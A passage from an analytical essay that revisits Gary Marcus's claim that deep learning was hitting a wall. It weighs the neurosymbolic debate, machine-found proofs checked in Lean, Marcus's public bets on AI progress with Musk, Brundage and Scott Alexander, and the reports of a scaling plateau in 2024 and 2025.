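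Marcus's main evidence was the *Nature* review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015). He quoted its last sentence, the call to replace rules with operations on large vectors, but left out the sentence before it, where they predict that major progress will come from systems that "combine representation learning with complex reasoning". Marcus is right that they were calling for replacement, but the two sentences together show that they still wanted machines to reason, using vectors instead of rules.

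The rest of the review fits this reading. LeCun and colleagues welcomed a network that had learned to sort a list of symbols, and another that read a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings* and could answer a question about where Frodo was. They doubted that understanding a sentence requires "anything like the internal symbolic expressions" of rule-based systems. In their 2021 lecture, the same three researchers said they wanted networks that could manipulate abstract variables "while working with real-valued vectors". In 2022, Browning and LeCun similarly described the aim of deep learning as behaving correctly with symbols in the world without manipulating symbols inside the machine.

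The published papers don't show a reversal, but Marcus has a better case about tone. Hinton had compared symbols to the aether, and LeCun had dismissed Marcus's 2018 defence of hybrids as "mostly wrong". Browning and LeCun mention neither remark. They also make the two sides sound closer than they were by saying that everyone agreed on "symbolic manipulation". Marcus uses the phrase for what happens inside a system, while they use it for what the system can do.

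Marcus ended his Noema reply by welcoming what he took to be LeCun's new commitment to combining the two traditions. According to Marcus, LeCun's only response was to share a brief rejoinder by Browning. LeCun's later statements confirm that he had made no such commitment. In 2025 Scientific American reported that he had called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. In 2026 he accepted one of classical AI's main ideas but still rejected its symbols. He told James Manyika of Google that intelligent machines should solve problems by search, which he credited to classical AI, but should search in "an abstract continuous representation space" and not in language.

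### Code and the model that writes it

Companies have since connected language models to much conventional software. In one early method, Program-Aided Language models, the model turns a word problem into a short Python program, the Python interpreter runs it, and the model puts the result back into words. The interpreter does the arithmetic correctly, but the model has to work out what to calculate, and if it writes the wrong program, the answer will be wrong.

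Marcus regards such systems as hybrids. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, published in July 2025, he argued that OpenAI and xAI had unintentionally proved him right (Marcus, 2025). The next year, after the source code of Claude Code leaked, he described the program in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He wrote that it had at its centre a 3,167-line file made up largely of if-then conditions, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting. He concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" and owed its success to being neurosymbolic.

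The leak shows that Claude Code contains a lot of hand-written rules, but not how much they contribute. Measuring that would require running the same model with and without the surrounding software, and then running the same software with a weaker model. The tests of language models with hand-written NetHack routines made the first comparison and found a real benefit, so Marcus may well be partly right about programming too. But long chains of if-then conditions are common in ordinary software, and nobody had built a comparable assistant from such rules alone.

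### Proofs and proof checkers

The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence, because a proof is strict symbol manipulation. Every step has to follow exactly from earlier ones, and a variable has to keep its meaning throughout. Many of these results involve Lean, a language in which people or machines can write proofs as code. A small program checks each step against fixed rules. Lean is a purely symbolic system. When combined with a neural network, it can check a finished proof, check attempts while the network is still searching, or supply rewards during training.

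Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a hybrid by almost any standard, since it combines a language model with a search through proofs that Lean verifies. Other results relied less on symbolic software. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said that it had neither trained this general-purpose reasoning model specifically for mathematics nor given it a framework for searching through proof strategies. Human mathematicians checked the proof.

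In August OpenAI published ten more results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with the mathematical arguments. OpenAI staff helped prepare the papers and translate the proofs into Lean. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that two publicly available models then proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat windows. This suggests that at least that proof did not need an elaborate framework of symbolic software, although a chat product may run some code in the background, and a statement is easier to prove when it is already known to be true.

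These results count heavily against the view that networks can't learn to manipulate symbols. A model can't produce a correct proof of an open problem by repeating its training data or by being roughly right. Engineers had written no rules of inference into the network, so it must have learned whatever it used to keep track of the argument. Marcus's tentative verdict of August 2022 no longer fits the best models, at least in mathematics. Browning and LeCun's guess that a network could learn this kind of reasoning looks right. They had expected it to come from richer kinds of data and better models of the world, but it came largely from language models and reinforcement learning.

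According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), OpenAI released 722 articles on 6 October and said that its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or had gone back and forth with Lean. OpenAI had not disclosed this, the failure rate or the training method. If Lean helped to find the proofs, symbols contributed far more than if it only confirmed them. Marcus thought the system could be a step towards AGI or "just be a clever leveraging of Lean" in a field where machines can check the answers.

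The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds another complication, because a person helped throughout. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasised that Alpöge, a mathematician with expertise in AI, had guided the model for months. The result is impressive evidence of what a network can contribute, but it can't show what a network would do alone. The May result, though much less famous, is more useful for this dispute.

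### What each side means by "hybrid"

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether hybrids have won, because they define "hybrid" differently. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call their field a "broad church" and include both AlphaProof and language models that use code interpreters. In a footnote, they ask whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. They say they "gloss over the point", although Marcus's claims about coding assistants depend on the answer.

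In October 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen took the opposite view of the same systems. He argued that networks that use outside symbol systems fulfil old ideas from connectionism, the theory that minds work like neural networks. David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues had suggested in 1986 that people do long multiplication by combining simple pattern recognition with pencil and paper. The symbols are on the page, and the brain only has to recognise what to write next. If that is right, a language model that uses a calculator is no more a hybrid of neural network and symbol system than the brain of a person who uses one.

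| Verdict | What counts as the system | What makes it a hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2025 and 2026: tool use and coding assistants vindicate hybrids | The whole product | Conventional software does an important part of the work |
| Marcus, 2022: "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid" | The trained system | It manipulates symbols internally, however it came to do so |
| Browning and LeCun, 2022: a built-in symbol module is probably unnecessary | The trained system | People designed a module of discrete symbols for it |
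| Lampinen, 2026: outside symbols fulfil connectionist ideas | The neural network, with tools as part of its surroundings | Built-in symbols inside the network |

Each verdict is reasonable under its own definition. Marcus's broad definition suits an engineer, who cares about the whole product and has good reason to add a calculator. It matches his advice in Nautilus to combine the two methods, but it is a weak test of his theory of the mind, because a network that can reason well may still use a tool to save effort. Lampinen's narrower definition suits a psychologist asking what the network itself has learned, but it could mislead a buyer, who might not get reliable answers without the tools.

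Marcus's 2022 definition of a hybrid causes the most trouble. If a network becomes a hybrid by learning to manipulate symbols, then the success that Browning and LeCun hoped for would also count as a success for Marcus, and no achievement of deep learning could be evidence against hybrids. Marcus was right that how an ability arises is a separate question from how it works, and researchers may one day find something like algebra inside a trained network. But people in the industry who say that deep learning is enough usually mean that engineers don't have to build in symbols, and a network that learned them would prove those people right.

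### The four reasons for hybrids

Marcus's practical case in Nautilus doesn't depend on any theory of the mind, and later systems let readers judge his four reasons separately.

Marcus's first argument, that much of the world's knowledge exists mainly in symbols, has held up worst. Recipes and history are mostly in ordinary text, and a language model can learn from text without anyone translating it into logic. Such translation has proved very hard. Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to write down common sense as formal statements, now has more than 25 million of them. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea". Databases and search engines still help language models, though, because they can supply recent or obscure facts.

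Marcus's second reason, that deep learning was bad at arithmetic, was true in 2022. Having a model call a calculator is dependable and takes little compute, and companies adopted this solution, much as he would have advised. But the 2026 proofs make it hard to argue that networks are bad at arithmetic because they can't follow exact rules at all.

The third reason was that symbols were better for tasks such as complex reasoning, exact calculation and formal checking. Symbolic programs still do very well at problems that people can state exactly. In a Lean community (2026) discussion, Shreyas Srinivas recalled a project on the laws of algebra in which modern AI was "next to useless" while classical theorem provers excelled. That project began in 2024, before the models that produced the results above. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports a Tufts University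 study on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs. Purely neural robot models solved small versions but broke down as the number of rings grew, and a hybrid with a symbolic planner did better. The shortest solution for n rings takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three rings and 255 for eight, but a planner is ideal for the puzzle because a simple rule generates every move. Proving a new theorem is different because nobody knows the steps in advance, and neural networks have overtaken the older programs at that task.

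Formal checking is the part of Marcus's case that has held up best. Alpöge's proof is 250,000 pages long, and a mathematician reading ten pages an hour would need about 12 years of full-time work to finish it. As networks produce longer arguments, people will depend more on exact programs to check them. But programs such as Lean can check only what somebody has stated exactly, such as a theorem, and there is no formal definition of a correct diagnosis or a safe left turn.

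Marcus's fourth reason was that neural networks are black boxes and that hybrids might be easier to understand. Proof checkers have made some of the networks' results more trustworthy without showing how the networks work. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the quantum computing theorist Henry Yuen found the main idea of OpenAI's paper on a problem in his field buried deep in the text, and he wrote that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". In *Proofs and Prompts*, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results that Lean has verified, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He won't say he knows they are true until he has studied them himself.

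## Bets and stated probabilities

Marcus's Nautilus essay set no deadlines, but within three months he was making dated forecasts and offering to bet money on them. Scott Alexander replied with percentage probabilities, and one of Alexander's readers bet him $100 about AI-generated pictures. That bet has a clear winner. Most of the other forecasts are still open, and some are worded so loosely that both sides could claim to have been right.

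### The offer to Elon Musk

On 30 May 2022 Elon Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered the next day to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong, and published the terms in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Adapting a list he had written with Ernest Davis, he named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

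- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
- Read a novel and reliably answer the same sort of questions, going beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert. Gluing together existing libraries would not count.
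- Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a program can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these. Marcus argued that if it could do only one or two, nobody could say it had achieved the "general" part of AGI.

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other supporters brought the pool to $500,000 within days. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation had offered to host the bet on the foundation's website. Musk never replied, so no bet was made. The list is still worth scoring because it commits Marcus to specific tasks and a date.

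Marcus changed the terms once, in June 2024, when he added a note that a single system would have to do all three tasks, since three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". This requirement fits the purpose of the bet, but it wasn't in the original terms and makes the bet harder for Musk's side to win.

Forecasters have favoured Musk from the start. In June 2022, *Mantic Monday* (Alexander, 2022) reported that users of Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, thought Musk would probably win if he took the bet. By January 2025, they gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the five tasks before 2030, according to figures listed beside the Metaculus page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

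### Where the five tasks stand

AI has come closest to completing the task about proofs. On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom released a version of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a proof-checking language. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of code. Nine days later, the company released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a Lean version of a roughly 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

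People planned and supervised this work, but Marcus's wording doesn't rule that out. The word "arbitrary" is a harder condition, and nobody could meet it if it's read literally, because some published proofs are wrong. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a problem in a published argument that forced them to use a different one. For another bet, Marcus later accepted a softer test, in which an AI must correctly convert all 20 of a set of papers from different areas of mathematics. A question on the prediction market Manifold instead requires an AI that can convert at least 75% of the proofs posted to a large online archive in 2029. A system that succeeds with 95% of papers would easily pass Manifold's test, but would have only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of converting all 20 papers correctly. Axiom's results make it likely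 that AI will meet the 75% standard well before 2029, and perhaps the 20-paper standard too.

The code task has a similar problem. Coding assistants can easily write programs of 10,000 lines, but "bug-free" is a very high standard. If a programmer leaves an average of one bug in every 10,000 lines, scattered at random, the chance that a program of that length has no bugs is about 37%, so even this excellent programmer would not be reliable by Marcus's standard. Counting Axiom's 43 million lines would be a stretch. They are code, and Lean has checked every logical step, but experts directed the work, and the result is a proof rather than a program for a non-expert.

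For films and novels, the result depends on how a judge interprets "accurately" and "reliably" and on which works the judge chooses. Alexander pointed out in 2022 that Google's LaMDA could already discuss *Les Misérables*, and he took Marcus to mean a new novel that nobody had written about. In January 2025, Metaculus users forecast a 99% chance that AI would pass the novel task before 2030. Films may be harder, because visual mistakes made up most of the wrong answers when Kelly and colleagues tested leading models on simple questions in November 2026.

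Cooking is much further off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus in 2026 that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. Brooks isn't neutral, since he founded a robot company with Marcus, but people would notice a robot that could cook in any kitchen. The 302 people who answered Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* put the chance at 26% in 2025.

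If robots still can't cook in 2029, Musk's side would need AI to succeed at three of the other four tasks. A lenient judge might well decide it had, but a judge who allowed no bugs and no mistakes about any novel might never do so. On current evidence Musk would be the favourite, though Marcus's later demand for a single system reduces his chances.

### Later offers, and a bet with Miles Brundage

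In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus challenged him again, offering to bet $1 million of his own money, and Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus writes in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that the Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the offer and got no answer. Marcus would have won the bet. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet another $1 million and again heard nothing.

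Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which the two men published on 30 December 2024, sets out the terms. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, as decided by mutually accepted judges. The list keeps four of the five tasks from Marcus's offer to Musk and drops cooking, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. It adds writing short biographies and obituaries without invented facts, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and learning almost any new video game within hours. The last three tasks are writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel, all with little or no human involvement.

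Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Both men promised to give their stakes to charity whatever happens, and the winner only chooses the charities. If they were betting only for money, Brundage would need to be more than 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile (20,000 ÷ 22,000).

The terms of the bet favour Marcus more than the odds suggest. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so even if AI does everything else on the list, he still needs a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. A mathematical result from 2026 might count as the discovery, but judges would have to decide whether a proof is science and how much people helped. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) wrote that AI could not have done it without the mathematician, which would rule that result out. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave Marcus an 83% chance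 of winning, and Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* put it at 85.5% that October.

On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved, out of the ten, "still looks to be approximately zero". He didn't go through them one by one, and he was writing before Axiom's releases, which make zero look too low now. But Brundage needs AI to solve eight of the ten to win the bet, and he has a year left.

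Marcus also has a bet with Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics. They made it in October 2022, and it came up again in October 2026.

### Alexander's percentages

In June 2022, Marcus and Alexander argued more about how AI would get to AGI than about when. Alexander ended his second post that month with five forecasts, and Marcus replied with his own figures. Only the first two forecasts in the table have a deadline. The other three can't be scored until most people agree that some system is AGI.

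| Alexander's forecast | His probability | Marcus's reply | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | Basically agreed | Came true |
| Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | "Deep learning based" is too vague | Probably true for text |
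| AGI will be a descendant, in some important way, of the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" is too soft | Open |
| It will also need no paradigm shift centred on symbolic systems that people add deliberately | 66% | 80% that symbols must be part of it | Open |
| It will need no further paradigm shift of any kind | 40% | 90% that AI needs one | Open |

Marcus settled the forecast about a better model in 2025, when he acknowledged "one more huge advance" since the essay. It is less clear whether the forecast about embarrassing errors came true. Alexander suggested beating a ten-year-old as one possible test. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, the best models did better on a single try than adult volunteers, so they would very probably beat a ten-year-old too. But they still make some embarrassing errors, especially with pictures, and Alexander never said how many would count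 as "few".

Marcus compared his 80% for symbols with 34% for Alexander, which he got by subtracting 66 from 100. The 34% isn't quite right, because Alexander's 66% was for an AGI that descends from GPT-3's kind of deep learning and has no symbolic systems deliberately added. He gave 90% to a descendant of any sort, so a descendant with added symbols gets 24% (90 − 66). The remaining 10% is for an AGI that doesn't descend from GPT-3 and might or might not use symbols. Alexander's figure for symbols was therefore between 24% and 34%, and the two men's estimates may have differed by more than Marcus thought.

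Alexander and Marcus were closer on whether AGI would need a paradigm shift. Alexander gave a 40% chance that it would not, and Marcus gave 10%. Both thought a shift more likely than not, so at even odds they would have wanted the same side of the bet. They could still have bet at three to one, with Alexander staking $100 on no shift and Marcus staking $300 on a shift. By his own estimate, Alexander would expect to gain 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $100, or $60. By his, Marcus would expect to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $300, also $60.

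Marcus replied "challenge accepted" to Alexander's forecasts about symbols and paradigm shifts, but the two did not bet on them. Alexander had presented the forecasts as beliefs, and neither man named a stake, odds or a judge. Marcus added a third probability, a less than 20% chance that scaling and the existing types of neural network alone would produce AGI and reliable reasoning. He also acknowledged that he might be right that a paradigm shift was needed but wrong about what it would be.

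### Words that fit either result

Marcus immediately saw that "descendant" was ambiguous. If the first AGI were half language model and half something like Cyc, the hand-written store of common sense, supporters of GPT-3 could say that it descended from their model, and Marcus could claim what he called a "moral victory" for hybrids. Alexander's forecast about deliberately added symbols seems more precise, but judging it still requires deciding whether a code interpreter or a proof checker makes a system neurosymbolic.

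The term "paradigm shift" is even less clear. Alexander did not count adding sensors, robot bodies or larger attention windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as a paradigm shift. He also said the first AGI would differ from the AI of 2022 not much more than the AI of 2022 differed from the AI of 2015. But researchers invented the transformer in 2017, so by that yardstick a change as big as the transformer would not count as a paradigm shift.

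Marcus set a much lower bar. He would count it as a shift if researchers made the language model one component of a larger system with a memory for storing and looking up statements. A reader asked under his post whether Memorizing Transformers, a design from earlier that year with an external memory, already qualified. Many of today's AI agents keep notes in files and read them later, so Marcus could reasonably say that the shift has happened by his standard, while Alexander could say that it hasn't because these agents have a transformer at the centre.

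Alexander and Marcus can also both fairly claim that reasoning models fit their forecasts. These models are still neural networks descended from GPT-3, as Alexander expected, but laboratories train them in a new way, which Marcus has cited as proof that scaling was not enough.

Alexander looked for a neutral wording and asked Marcus for a probability on a Metaculus question about whether all or most of the first AGI would be based on deep learning. Marcus wouldn't give a clear one because it is hard to define "most" of a system, and Alexander found that understandable. A workable bet would have had to list the allowed components in advance and name somebody to inspect the finished system.

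### A GPT-10 that was only bigger

Marcus's promise to admit on video that he was wrong does not use these terms, because it applied only to a model with a particular design. He first made the promise in May 2022 to Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, a researcher in Edinburgh who wanted falsifiable predictions. The model had to be "just like GPT-3, no extra bells and whistles, just bigger", and it had to follow whole novels and films and tell people when to laugh.

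No model could do this if the wording is taken literally. GPT-3 could not take in pictures or sound, and it could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 English words. Adding parameters alone would not let it watch a film or take in even a chapter of most novels at once. Alexander had allowed for sensors and larger attention windows in his forecast, but Marcus might count these as bells and whistles.

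Nobody has built a giant copy of GPT-3, so Marcus owes no video. He wouldn't owe one even if a current model understood every novel and film perfectly, because current models differ from GPT-3 in much more than size. The promise expresses his view that scaling alone is not enough, but the promise is almost impossible to test. The film and novel tasks he offered Musk are a more useful test because they allow any method.

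### Five pictures

Alexander's bet with Vitor, a commenter on his blog, was far more specific. In June 2022 DALL-E 2 had trouble with compositionality, getting the right objects but combining them wrongly. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. Vitor thought that truly solving it was as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100 that on 1 June 2025 the best image program would, or would not, be able to draw these five scenes:

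- A stained-glass image showing a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth
- An oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- A digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- A 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

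The program would get ten tries at each scene. Alexander would win if, for three of the five scenes, at least one picture was right in every detail. The blogger Gwern agreed to settle disputes.

These rules were generous to Alexander. A program that drew each of the five scenes correctly only 6.7% of the time would have an even chance of at least one success in ten tries at any given scene (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5), and therefore an even chance of winning the bet. This made the bet a poor test of reliability, which was Marcus's main concern.

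Even so, Alexander claimed victory much too early. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, from September 2022, he credited Google's Imagen with three of the five scenes. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Parti, another Google program, got two scenes right and a third only on its eleventh try. Readers objected to the Imagen score, and Edwin Chen had his staff at Surge AI judge the pictures. The staff accepted only the picture of the cat. The llama's bell was unclear, and the robot didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim.

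Chen tried again in January 2024 and gave DALL-E 3 two out of five, for the cat and the farmer. The raven still didn't have the key in its mouth. The 85 people who answered Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) had put the chance of success by the end of 2023 at 90%. One miss at 90% is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the same website's 96% for the Musk tasks.

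On 1 June 2025, the last possible day, ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, says it did so on the first try, and he admits that the judges had been right to reject the earlier programs, which got some details right by coincidence. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting a slightly off-colour basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Five first-try successes are much better evidence than the bet required, but five pictures alone justify 95% confidence only that the program gets such scenes right more than about 55% of the time.

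Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had changed the terms to allow robots, announced a win, retracted it and announced another, all without consulting him. Alexander accepted the criticism and apologised in *Open Thread 390*.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but did not accept that AI had "mastered" compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, he wrote, so OpenAI might have trained its program on them or on similar pictures. He then asked the same program for five characters in a row on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed all four times. In one picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel.

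Marcus's suspicion about the training data is reasonable in general but weak here. He reports that the program correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it. He had made up the scene, which is about as complicated as those in the bet. Alexander also said that the program could draw other scenes of similar difficulty.

But Marcus was right about the word "mastered", and Alexander's own post supplied some of the evidence. It included a harder picture that the program got wrong, of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven holding a key. Alexander suspected that the program had something like a limited working memory, though he admitted that a smart person could follow a description of any length.

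Longer descriptions are harder even for a program with a steady error rate. If it gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will draw a scene with four details correctly 66% of the time and one with ten only 35% of the time. Marcus's stage also had several things that photographs almost never show, such as a dog with five legs, which the program may tend to draw with four. Together, the bet and his test show that the program has some ability to draw what is described, but that this ability is limited. Neither result separates the effect of scale from that of new methods, since GPT-4o doesn't make pictures in the same way as DALL-E 2.

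Marcus ended with a new prediction for Alexander, that failures of this kind would still be "easy to find at the end of 2027". He had found half a dozen in less than an hour. If he and Alexander want to settle the matter this time, they will have to agree on how long a search can take and still count as easy.

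## The title in later reports of a plateau, 2023 to 2026

Many people repeated the essay's title, though few bet on its claims. In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) counts at least three times when headlines suggested that AI had hit a wall: Marcus's essay, a run of news reports in late 2024, and the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Something different had supposedly stalled each time, and the evidence ranged from published test scores to remarks by anonymous sources.

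### GPT-4 and Altman's talk in Cambridge

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after the essay's first anniversary, which made the title easy to mock. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the MMLU exam questions, up from 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also said it had accurately forecast the model's final loss from training runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation, so loss was still following the scaling curve. If Marcus's "may already" is read as a forecast, GPT-4 was evidence against it. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from size, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training data.

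In November 2023, Marcus judged GPT-4 "surely better" but said that higher benchmark scores were not the same as "foundational progress". In June 2024, people were still joking about the idea that deep learning would hit a wall, and Marcus recalled in Fortune that Elon Musk circulated a meme about it that month.

By then Sam Altman was placing less emphasis on model size. In April 2023 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the era of ever-larger models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. That November, in a talk at Cambridge, he said that the field needed another breakthrough. He thought language models could still improve a lot but doubted that improving them would lead to AGI, because a system that had learned to imitate human text probably wouldn't discover new physics.

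Marcus quoted the passage on 16 November and called it "the sweetest vindication of all". He had good reason to on the question of scaling alone. But Altman had not mentioned symbols or reported a slowdown. He thought the existing method was far from exhausted, which is nearly the opposite of Marcus's 2022 suggestion that it was already running into limits.

Marcus counted Bill Gates and Yann LeCun as two more converts. Gates had said that he did not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4, and Marcus guessed that Gates had seen early versions of it, since he still owned a lot of Microsoft, which owned a lot of OpenAI. GPT-5 didn't come out for another 21 months, so anything Gates had seen was probably not much like the final product. In *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, Marcus says that LeCun turned against language models in December 2022, and suspects this was because ChatGPT had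 just eclipsed Galactica, a model from LeCun's own company. LeCun's tone certainly changed, but he had already written in May 2022 that scaling was necessary but not sufficient, so his opinion had changed less than Marcus suggests.

### The reports of late 2024

In a May 2024 talk, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, compared the computers behind OpenAI's successive models to a shark, an orca and a whale. Nine months later, Marcus wrote in Fortune that "the whale still hasn't come". He dated the first signs of trouble to early November 2024, when the investor Marc Andreessen said companies were adding chips as fast as before but no longer getting the improvements in intelligence.

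Three news reports followed within a week. The Information wrote on 9 November that some OpenAI employees who had tried the company's next big model, code-named Orion, thought it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The article said Orion might not be reliably better at programming. On 11 November Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Google's and Anthropic's new models were also falling short of expectations or running late.

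All three reports were about how much improvement a company got from a bigger pretraining run, and none came with published scores. Most of the sources were anonymous employees, and reporters at different outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so the reports can't be counted as independent evidence. Sutskever was the best source because he had helped build the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and few people had done more to promote scaling. But he had also left OpenAI that spring to found a rival company, which gave him a reason to say that the old approach was reaching its limits.

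Many articles turned this into a story about AI as a whole. Lovely links to pieces from CNN, The Verge, Business Insider, Platformer, Futurism and Fast Company, though Fast Company specified that "model supersizing" had hit a wall. Lovely suggests that many readers were ready to believe the broader version because they felt that chatbots had hardly improved since GPT-4.

Altman replied on X the same week, "there is no wall". He didn't specify what he meant by a wall and gave no figures. OpenAI's next releases gave some support to both him and The Information's sources. In December 2024 the company announced o3, a reasoning model that did much better than its predecessors in mathematics, programming and science. In February 2025 it released Orion as GPT-4.5, which was an improvement but expensive, and soon discontinued it.

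Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguished between two kinds of scaling that most of the coverage had not separated. After the announcement of o3, he wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that companies had found large returns in a newer technique, getting a model to reason at length before it answers. They could now scale up both that technique and the underlying models, so he expected faster progress in 2025 than in 2024. Clark was not a neutral observer, but by one measure his forecast came true. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of programming task the best models could complete doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and about every 135 days in the first part of 2025.

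### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI released the first public reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. To train such a model, a company starts with an ordinary language model and gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or code to debug. The model writes out a long attempt, the program checks the result, and reinforcement learning makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. People don't have to write example reasoning for the model to copy. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, told Lovely that models had moved from predicting words and pleasing human raters to learning to "be successful and competitive".

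The effect on checkable problems was large. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students, OpenAI reported that its ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% on a single try. It also reported that o1's score rose by roughly the same amount each time the company multiplied the computation for reinforcement learning, or for working on each answer, by the same factor.

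After that, "scaling" could refer to pretraining, reinforcement learning or the time a model spends on an answer, and smaller gains from one were little evidence of smaller gains from the others. In 2022, a report that pretraining was bringing smaller gains had been a good reason to expect slower progress, but by the end of 2024 it was a much weaker one.

Altman himself described diminishing returns from scaling. In his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*, he wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, increasing spending from $10 million to $100 million produces the same improvement as increasing it from $10 billion to $100 billion. Altman thought the money would be well spent because he expected the value of each further step in intelligence to grow much faster than its cost. Marcus disputes this in his recent arguments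 about cost.

The rapid progress of reasoning models may also be partly due to their late start. If a company uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning, it can increase that amount fiftyfold while raising the total by only about half. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the total, increasing it another tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5. On similar reasoning, *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning had become a sizeable part of the computation used.

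### GPT-5 and the summer of 2025

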